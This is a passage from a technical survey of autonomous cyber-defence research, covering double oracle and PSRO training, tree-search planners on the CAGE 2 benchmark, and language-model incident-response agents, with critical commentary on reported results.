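2. The defender learns to restore the server immediately. A Restore beats an escalation on the same step, so the attacker wastes its turn.
3. The attacker stops escalating and exploits the server again on every step. The defender keeps restoring it and loses a point each time.
4. A defender that ignores the exploits saves those points, but then escalation works again.

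As in the two-server game, any predictable choice has a counter, so both sides need to randomise. The thesis trained them to do this with a form of fictitious play. Each new policy trained against opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations, then joined its own side's pool. The first defender met only an untrained attacker and learned never to restore anything, and the first trained attacker scored 56.2 points. After 100 generations, the defenders restored the server with some probability after an exploit, and attackers typically scored a little over 5.

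The thesis also reports a test of its best defender against four new attackers trained only against that defender. The most successful scored 5.36, compared with 5.39 for the most damaging attacker in the training pool. The new attackers used the same algorithm and network design as the old ones, so another kind of attacker might still have found a weakness.

The scores also suggest that the two sides had not reached equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the smallest average loss a defender can guarantee equals the largest average score an attacker can guarantee. The best defender lost about 5.4 to the attacker that did best against it, while a specially trained defender held the best attacker to 3.97, so at least one of the best defender and the best attacker was well short of optimal play. The thesis's exploitability figures do not show this gap because the thesis sets the exploitability of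 the best policy found on each side to zero.

### The double oracle algorithm

Training against opponents drawn evenly from the pool is slow. In the thesis, the newest attacker appeared in 10% of the defender's training games at generation 10 but 2% at generation 50, so defenders took longer and longer to respond to a newly discovered attack. The double oracle algorithm instead weights opponents according to the equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far. Each player has an oracle, which is any procedure that returns a best response.

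Suppose the two-server game has a third server, where an unguarded attack causes a loss of only 1. The algorithm starts with one strategy for each side:

1. The defender guards the first server and the attacker attacks it, so the loss is 0. The attacker's best response is to attack the second server, which raises the loss to 4. The algorithm adds that strategy. The defender already has its best response.
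2. The defender still has one strategy, and the attacker now has two. At equilibrium in this small game, the attacker always attacks the second server. The defender's best response is to guard that server, which reduces the loss from 4 to 0, so the algorithm adds this strategy too.
3. With two strategies each, the equilibrium is the mixture from the original game, with an average loss of 2.86. An attack on the third server would gain only 1, and guarding it would raise the defender's average loss to 5.71. Neither side can gain from a new strategy, so the algorithm stops.

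Unlike alternating training, the algorithm keeps old strategies, so a defender that learns to guard the second server does not forget how to guard the first. The algorithm also never had to include the third server in the game it solved. Leaving out strategies makes the game only slightly smaller here, but much smaller when most possible strategies are poor. If the best responses are exact, the algorithm converges to an equilibrium of the full game, as *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* notes.

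### Trained networks as best responses

In a network simulator, finding an exact best response is itself an intractable problem. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to approximate it. Each strategy in the small game is now a complete trained policy. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe the loop:

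1. Simulate every pairing of a defender policy with an attacker policy, and record the average scores in a table.
2. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train one new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, and add both to the table. Repeat until neither new policy does better than its side's current mixture.

The finished defender is a mixture of trained policies, from which it draws one according to the equilibrium probabilities.

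Solving the table takes milliseconds, but each round also requires training a new defender and a new attacker. Even in the thesis's 12-step game, the defender needed at least 113,000 practice games and the attacker at least 138,000. A generation took about half an hour, so 100 took about two days. Training is harder when a defender can act on any combination of machines at once, because 20 machines have more than a million combinations. *CyGym* deals with this by changing one part of a combined action at a time and keeping the versions that a critic network scores highest.

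The table also takes time to fill. With 21 policies on each side there are 441 pairings, and at four episodes per pairing Lanier and colleagues need 1,764 episodes. They regard this as the main bottleneck and try to avoid most of the simulations. Whether a player can gain by switching policy depends only on how its policies do against the opponents that the equilibrium uses. If there are n_D defender and n_A attacker policies, and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of pairings that matter is

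n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

If each side has 21 policies and the equilibrium uses two of them on each side, 80 of the 441 pairings include at least one policy that the equilibrium uses. If it uses twelve on each side, 360 do. The equilibrium is unknown at the start, so the method estimates which pairings matter, simulates those and predicts the rest with a learned model.

In one artificial game with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Lanier and colleagues simulated 5% of the table in each round and reached an exploitability of 0.024 after twelve rounds. Choosing pairings at random gave 0.113, while simulating the whole table gave 0.036, which was not significantly different from 0.024. In a resource-allocation game whose equilibrium used many more strategies, simulating the whole table was clearly better, at 0.045 compared with 0.082. The method also did best with very few simulations in CyGym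 and in a new simulator whose hosts are language-model agents. In those two tests, exploitability measured how much could be gained by switching to other policies in a fixed pool of six or seven per side, so the defenders were not tested against new attackers.

How much this saves depends on how much computation training takes. In the thesis, 100 generations required at least 25 million training games, while scoring all 10,000 pairings of defenders and attackers at 50 games each would take 500,000 games. Lanier and colleagues count training episodes separately. Their method would help most when the simulator is slow and policies learn quickly.

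*Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) applies equilibrium to individual actions in CybORG. A joint critic estimates the value of each combination of attacker and defender actions in the current state. These values form a payoff table, and the method trains both policies towards its equilibrium.

### When the best response is not the best

The double oracle guarantee no longer holds when best responses are approximate, because a poorly trained attacker can make the loop stop too early.

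Such an attacker also distorts the estimate of exploitability. In the original two-server game, choosing which server to guard by a fair coin toss has an exploitability of 2.14. If training produced only an attacker that always attacks the second server, the average loss would be 2 and the estimate would be 2 − 2.86 = −0.86, although exploitability can never be negative.

A similar error can occur in CAGE 2. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) trained attackers against KEEP, the graph-based defender described earlier, and let them flood hosts with traffic as well as use the usual actions. An attacker trained on CAGE 2's reward disrupted the operational server on 0% of steps, while one trained with points for each stage of an attack disrupted it on 43%. Both attackers faced the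 same defender and had the same actions available, so testing only the first would have missed a serious weakness.

### Several learning methods in one game

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, extend the double oracle algorithm to make use of the growing number of open-source defenders. Empirical game-theoretic analysis treats trained policies as the possible moves in a game and estimates their payoffs by simulation. The usual double oracle algorithm uses one learning method to produce each side's new policy. Palmer and colleagues use several, and call this extension multiple response oracles. If one method gets stuck on a poor policy, another may find a better one, and the resulting payoff table shows how the methods perform against opponents that have also learned.

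Such a comparison can rank defenders differently from a benchmark with a scripted attacker. Against the script that attacked the first of the two servers 90% of the time, a defender that always guards the second server loses 9 on average, while one that always guards the first loses 0.4. Developers who relied on that script might discard the defender that guards the second server. That defender has a probability of 29% in the equilibrium because it stops the attack that the other defender allows. A policy's equilibrium probability therefore depends on both how it performs alone and what it adds to the rest of the pool.

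Training all these policies takes a long time, so Palmer and colleagues add potential-based reward shaping, which gives a learner more frequent feedback. The shaped reward is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward, γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ rates how favourable a state is. If Φ were minus the number of compromised hosts, a defender would gain roughly a point as soon as it cleaned a host and lose it if the attacker compromised the host again. With discounting, the added terms cancel over an episode except at the start and end. If Φ is zero at the end, every policy gets the same total adjustment from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the same. This matters for the double oracle, because a best response under a different reward might not be a best response in the original game. The staged reward that Potteiger and colleagues used lacks this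 guarantee. It gives the attacker points for flooding hosts even if this does not help it reach the server.

*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster on UK defence research, reports results for a multiple response oracle framework that BAE Systems developed. The framework produces an ensemble of defenders weighted by the equilibrium. The poster defines exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching from its current tactics to the best response that training can find. In CAGE 2, with attackers trained by PPO, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In PrimAITE, another simulator, a genetic algorithm produced the attackers, and exploitability fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036.

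An exact best response could not have scored below zero, because the attacker could have kept its existing tactics. The negative figure means that the final training run must have produced an attacker 12.5 points worse than the ones already available, so the poster's interpretation, "red unable to win", goes too far. The drop from 39.52 suggests that the defenders became harder for PPO to beat, but their true exploitability could be zero or higher. Although the test used a newly trained attacker, the poster lists only one learning method for the attackers in each simulator, so it does not show how the defenders would cope with an attacker built differently.

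### Two learners and one host

A small experiment shows why a defender's success against a learning attacker can be hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) trained two Q-learning agents against each other on a simulated host with 10 to 15 ports, of which 3 to 7 were vulnerable. To break in, the attacker had to send at least 300 requests to a vulnerable port from a single address, amid ordinary traffic. The defender could limit traffic from an address or to a port, close a port, or set a trap. The attacker gained 100 points for a break-in and lost 80 for being caught in a trap.

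The defender took the lead within the first 200 episodes and kept it. In the standard setting, it learned to limit traffic to particular ports and set a few traps, and the attacker's win rate stayed near zero. Without effective traps, the attacker succeeded more often. The defender could still hold the attacker back by limiting traffic heavily, but this affected more legitimate users.

The rules made the attacker's task difficult. It could change its address to get round a limit, but this reset its count of requests. It also earned its large reward only after a long series of requests, and Shahid and colleagues found that raising the required number slowed its learning. The low win rate could therefore reflect a strong defender, a game that favours defence, or an attacker that never learned to play well. Testing the defender on attackers from outside the training process could have helped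 to separate these explanations, but they did not do this. The paper also describes the agents both as deep Q-networks and as tables of Q-values, so it is unclear which produced the results.

Shahid and colleagues warn that learning becomes unstable when both sides update at once. They say alternating updates, pools of opponents or a shared critic reduce the problem. However, they list pools and shared critics as future work, so their experiment is not evidence that either helps.

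### Retraining a CAGE 2 defender

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against the attackers that had learned to beat it. These attackers had up to two new abilities. One was flooding a host with traffic, which could distract the defender but stopped the attacker from advancing on that host in the meantime. The other was a stealthy exploit that the defender detected only 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary one. The researchers trained each attacker four times and kept the most successful result.

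During retraining, KEEP faced both the learned attacker and CAGE 2's two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, so that it would not lose its ability to handle the scripted ones. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes. Before retraining, KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander.

| New attacker abilities | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
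|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploits | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Retraining removed most of the damage. Before retraining, the learned attacker with both new abilities disrupted the operational server on 63% of steps, but afterwards it no longer did. With stealthy exploits alone, it still disrupted the server on 8% of steps after retraining.

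Potteiger and colleagues call the losses against the scripted attackers marginal. The losses are small next to the gains, but the drop from −14.9 to −24.9 against B-line is larger than the gaps between the leading CAGE 2 entries. A benchmark using only the scripted attackers would rank the retrained defender below the original, even though the original's score falls sharply against an attacker with the new abilities.

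The retrained defender faced the same learned attacker in testing as in training, so the test did not show how it would perform against attackers outside the training pool. In double oracle terms, Potteiger and colleagues added one attacker and one response to it. They did not report the algorithm's next step, which is to train another attacker against the new KEEP. That step would show whether retraining had introduced a different weakness.

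## Planning by search while the attack is under way

Potteiger and colleagues had to retrain KEEP before it could handle an attacker with new abilities. A planner keeps a model of the network and the attacker, simulates possible futures from its current belief, and takes the action that does best in them, so it has no fixed policy to retrain. A trained policy also depends on a model, since it learned in a simulator, but it does most of its computing before the attack. Because a planner computes during the attack, a correction to its model can change its next decision.

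### One decision, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each action from many random simulations, and runs most of them on the actions that look promising. The version for partially observable problems, known as POMCP, starts each simulation from the defender's belief. It cannot compute that belief exactly because there are too many possible states. In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025), Hammar, Li and colleagues put the number of states in CAGE 2 at over 10⁴⁷.

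The planner instead keeps a sample of possible states, called particles. In the earlier example of one host with a 1% chance of being compromised, the host is compromised in about 10 of 1,000 particles. When an alert arrives, the planner weights each particle by how probable the alert is in that state, then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to the weights. The host is compromised in about 216 of these, which matches the 22% from Bayes' rule.

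The planner then builds a tree of possible sequences of actions and alerts:

1. It draws one particle at random and treats it as the true state for this simulation.
2. It chooses an action, simulates the action's effect, the attacker's move and the resulting alerts, and follows the matching branch. It repeats this until it reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree.
3. It adds the new sequence to the tree and continues the simulation for a few steps with a simple default policy.
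4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average return of every action along the path.
5. It returns to step 1 until time runs out, then takes the action with the highest average.
6. It observes the real alerts, updates its particles and starts again.

Two simulations with different hidden states but the same alerts share a branch, so the planner has to find an action that works well on average across both.

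In step 2, the planner picks the action a with the highest upper confidence bound:

Q(h, a) + c √( ln N(h) / N(h, a) )

Here h is the sequence of actions and alerts so far, and Q(h, a) is the average return of the simulations that took action a after h. N(h) counts the simulations that reached h, N(h, a) counts those that then took a, and c sets how strongly the planner favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 0.5 and 100 simulations have reached h. Restore has an average return of −3.0 over 95 of them, and Analyse has −3.3 over the other five. Adding the bonus for rarely tried actions gives −2.89 for Restore and −2.82 for Analyse, so the next simulation tries Analyse. The bonus for Analyse shrinks as it is tried more often, so the planner returns to Restore if the average for Analyse stays lower.

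### Causal pruning on CAGE 2

The search tree grows quickly. With 145 actions, there are 21,025 possible two-action sequences, before counting the alerts. The one CAGE 2 entry that searched ahead came last. In their 2024 paper on CAGE 2, Hammar and colleagues made search competitive with C-POMCP, a method that removes actions that could not help.

They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. An action is worth searching only if it can affect the total score and is not redundant. Analysing a host on the last step of an episode, for example, gives the defender information that it can no longer use. Finding all the useful actions exactly is at least as hard as solving the POMDP, so the method approximates them by looking at two consecutive steps. In CAGE 2 it excludes three kinds of action:

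- starting a decoy that is already running;
- removing malware from, or restoring, a host that is clean according to the belief;
- analysing, or placing a decoy on, a host that is compromised according to the belief.

This pruning makes the tree 90% to 95% smaller. An administrator could have written the same rules by hand, but trained defenders do not necessarily learn them. The second rule would exclude most of the Removes that made up over half of the Cardiff defender's moves. The search also benefited from using the Cardiff team's reduced set of actions.

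The table gives average scores for 100-step episodes.

| Defender | Time per decision | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff's trained policy | 0.0001 s | −13.7 | −17.2 |
| Search with causal pruning | 0.05 s | −25.1 | −18.3 |
| Search with causal pruning | 1 s | −17.4 | −16.3 |
| Search with causal pruning | 15 s | −13.0 | −15.9 |
| Search without pruning | 30 s | −29.5 | −44.3 |

Pruning clearly matters, since the pruned search does better in 0.05 seconds than the unpruned one in 30 seconds. The lead over the Cardiff policy is much less certain, because it is smaller than the variation between runs and there were only three runs.

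Hammar and colleagues describe their method as two orders of magnitude more efficient in computing time, because the Cardiff policy needed 2,000 minutes of training and the search needed none. This holds only for preparing a defender. At 15 seconds per decision, the search takes 25 minutes to run a 100-step episode, so 80 episodes take as long as the training did. The 2025 paper gives the training time as 300 minutes, which would reduce that to 12 episodes.

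They also prove that the chosen action converges to an optimal one as the number of particles and the search time grow without limit. The proof requires exact pruning. Their approximation is exact if the default policy is already optimal, but in the experiments the default policy was to do nothing. The theorem also doesn't show how close 15 seconds of search comes to the optimum.

In a further test, the layout of the staff and enterprise zones changed in every episode. The Cardiff policy's average fell to −429, while the pruned search scored −13.32. The scores and standard deviations of both the pruned and unpruned searches are identical to those on the fixed network, so Hammar and colleagues may have reused the earlier results. The trained policy's drop agrees with the other tests on rearranged networks, but the possible reuse weakens the evidence that search is unaffected.

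Maintaining a belief state can help even without search. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) combines PPO with a belief filter, and its policy also outperforms Cardiff's.

### Rollout from a simplified belief

C-POMCP starts every decision with a default policy that never acts. Rollout instead begins with a reasonable policy and uses simulation to improve it. To prepare this base policy, the 2025 method groups similar states, then rounds the belief over those groups to the nearest of a limited set of beliefs. This makes the problem small enough to solve with standard methods.

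For CAGE 2, Hammar and colleagues group states by the attacker's location, its next target and the decoys in place, which gives 427,500 groups. They use the coarsest possible rounding, which treats the most likely group as certain. The base policy still scores −15.2 against B-line. This fits Wolk and colleagues' finding that imperfect detection did little harm to the top scores in this game.

During the attack, the planner looks ahead from its current belief b and takes the action u that minimises

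g(b, u) + γ E[ J(b′) ]

Here g is the expected loss on this step, b′ is the belief after the next alerts, E averages over those alerts, and J is the estimated later loss if the defender follows the base policy from then on. The planner can estimate J by simulating the base policy for some number of steps. It can also look two steps ahead before switching to the base policy. If J is exact, the resulting policy is never worse than the base policy, but in practice J is an estimate. The guarantee also applies only to the network as modelled.

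To test adaptation, Hammar and colleagues made the decoys useless from step 20, as if the attacker had learned to recognise them. The table gives scores against B-line over 100 steps, written as negative numbers to match the other tables.

| Defender | Preparation | Time per decision | Decoys work | Decoys fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff's trained policy | 300 min | 0.01 s | −13.7 | −57.5 |
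| C-POMCP | None | 1 s | −17.4 | −44.5 |
| C-POMCP | None | 30 s | −13.3 | −38.7 |
| Base policy alone | 8.5 min | 0.01 s | −15.2 | −61.7 |
| One step of lookahead | 8.5 min | 0.01 s | −13.3 | −58.2 |
| Two steps, then 20 simulated | 8.5 min | 14.8 s | −13.2 | −37.9 |

While the decoys worked, almost all the benefit came from a single step of lookahead, which took a hundredth of a second. After they failed, longer planning reduced the loss by about a third. The planner adapted in about 15 seconds, compared with minutes or hours for retraining. Those 15 seconds start only once the model has been updated, and before that a person or another program must detect that the decoys no longer work.

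The method also ran on a testbed with eight virtual servers, where the defender had to decide which ones to recover. The planner and a PPO policy had similar average losses, 20.1 and 19.7, but PPO's results varied far more between runs. When new background processes changed the pattern of alerts, the planner's loss was 20.9 and PPO's was 49.7. Here the base policy without lookahead had a loss of 106. The planner took about 19 seconds per decision, which fitted within the testbed's 30-second steps. The simulated attacker in CAGE 2 waits while the defender searches, but a real one would not, so a planner facing a fast attack might have to fall back on its base policy.

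### ACDZero: searching inside a learned model

Both of these methods need a hand-built simulator. *ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a model for CAGE 4 from experience, following MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games without being given their rules. ACDZero trains three networks. The first, a graph neural network, condenses the observations so far into a list of numbers. The second takes these numbers and an action, and predicts the next list and the reward. The third estimates how promising each action is and how much return to expect. Training adjusts the model to predict rewards and returns, so its internal numbers need not correspond to the true condition of any host.

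The search runs entirely inside this model. At each point it selects the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where s is the list of numbers, P(s, a) is the learned estimate of how promising action a is, and the sum counts all simulations that have passed through s. ACDZero runs only 16 simulations per decision, and a CAGE 4 defender can have dozens of possible actions. The search therefore cannot try them all, and P largely determines which ones it considers.

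Unlike the CAGE 2 planners, ACDZero searches only during training. It trains a PPO policy to match how often the search's simulations chose each action. The finished defender uses this policy alone. It decides quickly but loses the main advantage of planning during an attack, because a change to the network model has no effect until someone retrains the policy.

ACDZero scored −150.03 against the standard scripted attacker, compared with KEEP's published −193.68. Li and colleagues call this a 29.2% improvement, but ACDZero's loss is about 22.5% smaller than KEEP's. Rice and colleagues question whether scores can be compared in this way, which the section after next discusses.

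Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The score was −175.23 without training to imitate the search, and −162.45 without random noise in the choice of first action. Without search it was −193.68, the same score and standard deviation that KEEP published. If they took this figure from KEEP instead of running their own network without search, some of the difference between it and the full system's score could come from other changes in design. ACDZero needed 30,000 training episodes and KEEP about 40,000, but each of ACDZero's steps took 2.5 times as much computation, so by these figures its training took nearly twice as much in total.

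### When the model is wrong

Search chooses actions as if its model of the network were accurate, as Hammar and colleagues note of their own rollout method. Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of what would work in the modelled network, but it cannot show that the real network is different.

Suppose a software update makes both detectors in the one-host example fire on 20% of clean hosts, while the planner's model still uses a rate of 3.3%. Among 10,000 hosts, both detectors fire on 81 compromised hosts and 396 clean ones. A host with two alerts therefore has a 17% chance of being compromised, below the one-third threshold for restoring it. The planner calculates 88% and restores all 477 hosts, and a longer search would not change this because it would use the same incorrect rate.

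Errors about the attacker can be harder to correct. In C-POMCP, each particle includes the attacker's strategy, so the belief can shift between the B-line and Meander scripts as alerts arrive. If a real attacker took over a host that neither script would attack at that point, there might be no particle with that host compromised. The pruning rules would then exclude restoring it, however long the search ran. A designer could add random particles or a rule for unexplained alerts, but the proof of convergence assumes the model is right.

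A policy trained in a faulty simulator has the same weakness and takes longer to correct. The case for search is strongest when changes are easy to notice and describe, such as a new server or a blocked connection, and weaker when the attacker's methods change. The CAGE 2 experiments do not measure how much a wrong model worsens the defence, since the planners used models of the same game and scripts they faced. Hammar and colleagues leave sensitivity to model errors for future work, and their method assumes an attacker that does not adapt to the defender.

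One remedy is to let the planner revise its model as it goes, as in conjectural online learning. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning* (Hammar and Li, 2025) combines this kind of learning with simplified beliefs. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) note in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* that accurate simulators are rarely available. Their planner uses an abstract model only to decide which machines to recover first, and a language model writes the commands.

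## Language models and other generative models in defence

A search planner needs a hand-built model of the network, and reinforcement learning needs a simulator to train in. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can propose a response without either. It accepts alerts and logs as written, and it has learned something about attacks, operating systems and security tools from its training text. Some researchers let the language model choose responses during an intrusion. Others use it beforehand to design rewards or give advice while a much smaller defender trains, and leave it out of the finished system.

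Results depend heavily on the model, and language models have improved quickly. Some published experiments used small models from 2024 and early 2025, and those models' low scores are weak evidence about current models.

### How a language model chooses a response

Most systems in which the model decides run a loop like this:

1. A program turns the latest alerts, and whatever else the defender knows about the network, into text.
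2. The language model receives this text with a set of instructions and returns an action in a fixed format, often with a reason.
3. A checker rejects any answer it cannot use. The system then asks again, falls back on a default action or does nothing.
4. The accepted action runs on the network, and its results go into the text for the next round.

The checker is necessary because language models hallucinate. Gao and colleagues use this word in incident response for actions that look plausible but are inappropriate. A simple checker can confirm that an action exists and names a real host, but not that the host is the right one or that a correctly written firewall rule will block any of the attacker's traffic. Catching those errors requires predicting or testing what the action would do.

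### A language-model team in CAGE 4

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) connected language models to CAGE 4, the benchmark with five defenders. On each step, a defender's model received its name, the mission phase, its last action and the outcome, messages from the other defenders, and a list of suspicious events. It had to return an action and a reason. If the program could not read the answer, the defender did nothing for that step. Each step was a new conversation, so the model had no memory of earlier alerts.

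Castro and colleagues mainly compared five defenders run by GPT-4o-mini with five run by KEEP, the graph-based reinforcement learning defender, which they had retrained with a new message format. Against several scripted attackers, the KEEP team averaged −493 and the GPT-4o-mini team −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language-model team did worse than no defence. The KEEP team took 45 seconds per experiment and the language-model team 4,705 seconds. If an experiment means the two 500-step episodes run in each setting, each decision took about 0.01 seconds with KEEP and 0.9 seconds with GPT-4o-mini.

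Castro and colleagues also ran mixed teams, with a language model defending the headquarters and KEEP agents defending the other four areas. OpenAI's o3-mini scored best of the four models in that role and DeepSeek-V3 worst. They sorted the reasons o3-mini gave for its decisions in one episode into four groups. Two of these, covering 194 of the 499 decisions, were mostly about decoys that had failed or were still starting up. The prompt contained no explanation of how many steps an action takes and no option to wait, so the model kept analysing hosts to find out what had gone wrong. It avoided Restore, possibly because the prompt included a warning that restoring a host disrupts its users.

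Some errors were misreadings, in which the model attributed one defender's message to another or changed the meaning of an action. In early trials that did not define the Remove action, a model treated it as disconnecting the host. A checker that tests only the format would accept all of these errors.

The prompt probably hurt the team's performance too. Castro and colleagues compared three prompts and chose one that gave the model the role of a security expert. This prompt scored best of the three with o1-mini but worst with GPT-4o-mini, at −3,810 compared with −2,888 for plain instructions. They also left out the scoring rules, which KEEP had trained on, because they wanted to see how a model would reason about a real network. The experiment shows that a small model from 2024, with no memory and little information about the task, was a poor substitute for a trained defender. It does not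 show how a stronger model with a better prompt would perform.

### Dividing the work between planner and executor

Singh and colleagues' hierarchy had divided each decision between a master policy and sub-policies. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, tested at which level of such a hierarchy a language model helps. They used the Cyberwheel simulator with networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. Every five steps, a planner chose which subnet to defend. At each step, an executor placed a decoy in that subnet, isolated one of its hosts or did nothing. A scripted attacker started from a random host and worked towards a server.

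The baseline used PPO to train both the planner and the executor, separately for each network. The language models had no training for the task. For each setting, the table gives the percentage of steps on which the attacker took over another host and the percentage on which it disrupted its target.

| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in both roles | 5.3 / 1.2 | 14.9 / 5.1 | 18.0 / 15.2 |
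| Llama-3.3-70B plans, PPO executes | 7.2 / 16.5 | 12.0 / 3.2 | 11.8 / 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B in both roles | 1.2 / 0.1 | 1.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B in both roles | 2.1 / 0.6 | 2.3 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 0.1 |
| Trendyol-70B (security model) in both roles | 1.3 / 0.1 | 8.7 / 2.8 | 14.5 / 11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in both roles | 10.6 / 4.5 | 17.9 / 5.8 | 17.0 / 14.1 |

The two larger general-purpose models did well at every network size when they controlled both levels. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker took over about one more host per 100-step episode and almost never reached its goal. The smallest model did no better than PPO overall. Extra training on security text did not guarantee success, since Trendyol-70B did well on the small network but badly on the large one. All the models' answers were valid actions, so the weak results came from poor choices, not formatting errors.

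Replacing only the planner helped on the two larger networks, but on the smallest one it raised the disruption rate from 1.2% to 16.5%. On the largest network, three planners (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) produced identical results to two decimal places. All runs used the same random seed and a deterministic executor, so the planners either chose the same subnets or made choices that the executor ignored. Doppalapudi and colleagues did not test a PPO planner with a language-model executor, which would show whether execution alone accounts for the improvement.

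None of the three measures counts how many healthy hosts the defender isolated. The reward deducts ten points for each one, but the results do not include the reward. A defender that cut off large parts of the network would also keep the attacker from spreading, so the low rates could have come with considerable disruption. A simple rule that isolated every host with an alert would have been a useful comparison, especially because the PPO baseline was weak on the larger networks.

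Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework*, had more success with a language model that only plans. Their system, CyberOps-Bots, has several reinforcement learning agents, each pre-trained for a different defensive job. The language model reads a description of the cloud network, retrieves similar attack sequences from a memory, and decides which agent to send where. A human operator can give it instructions in ordinary language. Peng and colleagues report 68.5% higher network availability than with competing algorithms, and 34.7% better starting performance, without retraining, when the scenario changes. Planning may have made more difference here because the planner has more to decide than the one in Cyberwheel, which could only direct a single executor to a subnet. Peng and colleagues acknowledge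 that a central planner is a single point of failure, and that an attacker might manipulate it through the text it receives.

### Filtering out bad actions by lookahead

Choosing from a short list of actions is easier than writing the commands that carry them out. Gao and colleagues had Codex, a coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT models, judge 150 response actions written by a small language model trained on security incidents. Codex rejected 22, or about 15%. If errors occur independently at that rate, a plan of five actions avoids them only about 45% of the time.

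Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, try to reduce these errors in three ways. First, they fine-tune the model by continuing its training on 68,000 incidents paired with suitable responses. Second, during an incident, the system retrieves relevant information and adds it to the prompt. Third, the model uses lookahead. It proposes several actions, predicts how the recovery would continue after each one, and selects the action with the shortest predicted recovery. A hallucinated action should do badly in this comparison because it brings the recovery no closer to completion.

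Hammar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that their method selects a hallucinated action. Under certain assumptions, more planning time can make this probability as small as desired. Suppose, for illustration, that each proposal independently has a 15% chance of being bad. The chance that three proposals are all bad is then about 0.3%, and it keeps falling as the model makes more proposals. But the lookahead also has to reject the bad ones. If it accepts every good action and 30% of the bad ones, about 5% of the actions it accepts will be bad, however many proposals the model makes. More planning time lowers this share only if longer simulation makes the lookahead more accurate, so a guarantee of this kind has to assume that it does.

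Both assumptions can fail together because the same language model proposes the actions and predicts their effects. If the model has wrongly learned that a command removes a piece of malware, it may propose that command repeatedly and predict success every time. The proposals are then not independent, and the lookahead repeats the mistake instead of catching it.

In experiments, recovery took up to 22% less time with the fine-tuned model than with the frontier models of 2025. The fine-tuned model has 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the largest models, and runs on ordinary hardware.

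#### Revising the plan when alerts differ

Gao and colleagues' in-context agent extends this approach. It uses a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, fine-tuned on 50,000 examples, and tracks a recovery through six yes-or-no questions: whether the defender has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored its services. For each decision, the model proposes three actions and simulates three complete recoveries for each action. It also predicts the next alerts. If the predictions differ clearly from the real alerts, GPT-5.2, a much larger model, suggests a different explanation of the attacker's tactics, and the agent plans again.

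The agent's recovery times were up to 23% shorter than those of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on incident logs from four public datasets. Time was measured in units rather than minutes. Each action counted as one unit, or two if GPT-5.2 judged it superfluous, and a failed recovery counted as 20. Failure rates were similar for all the models, so the improvement mainly reflects plans with fewer unnecessary actions, as judged by GPT-5.2, which was also part of the system. When Gao and colleagues removed parts of the agent, they found that fine-tuning and lookahead mattered most. Revising the tactics added little, which they suspect was because most of the test incidents needed only about five actions.

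The score also excludes planning time. A five-action plan took 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or four minutes per action. A planner this slow is better suited to evidence collection and recovery than to the first attempt to contain a fast-moving attack. A playbook or a small trained policy could isolate the affected machines while the language model plans the remaining steps.

### Testing commands on a copy of the network

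Running a command on a copy of the network is a stronger check than asking a language model to predict its effect. Gao and colleagues' system uses a digital twin for this. A conventional planner chooses which server to recover next, and a fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-14B proposes commands for it. The system runs the commands in the twin, rejects those that fail and compares the rest by their measured running times. The language model then uses the results to update its estimate of how far the recovery has progressed.

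Gao and colleagues staged three attacks on a test network of five servers, compromising three, four or all five of them. They compared their system with four frontier models from 2026 (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and gave each one the same order of recovery. Over 50 runs per attack, their system fully recovered the network about 90% of the time, while the frontier models stayed below 75%. Its commands also took 15.1% less time to run on average. This figure excludes time spent planning, generating text and testing in the twin, so the whole process may not have been faster.

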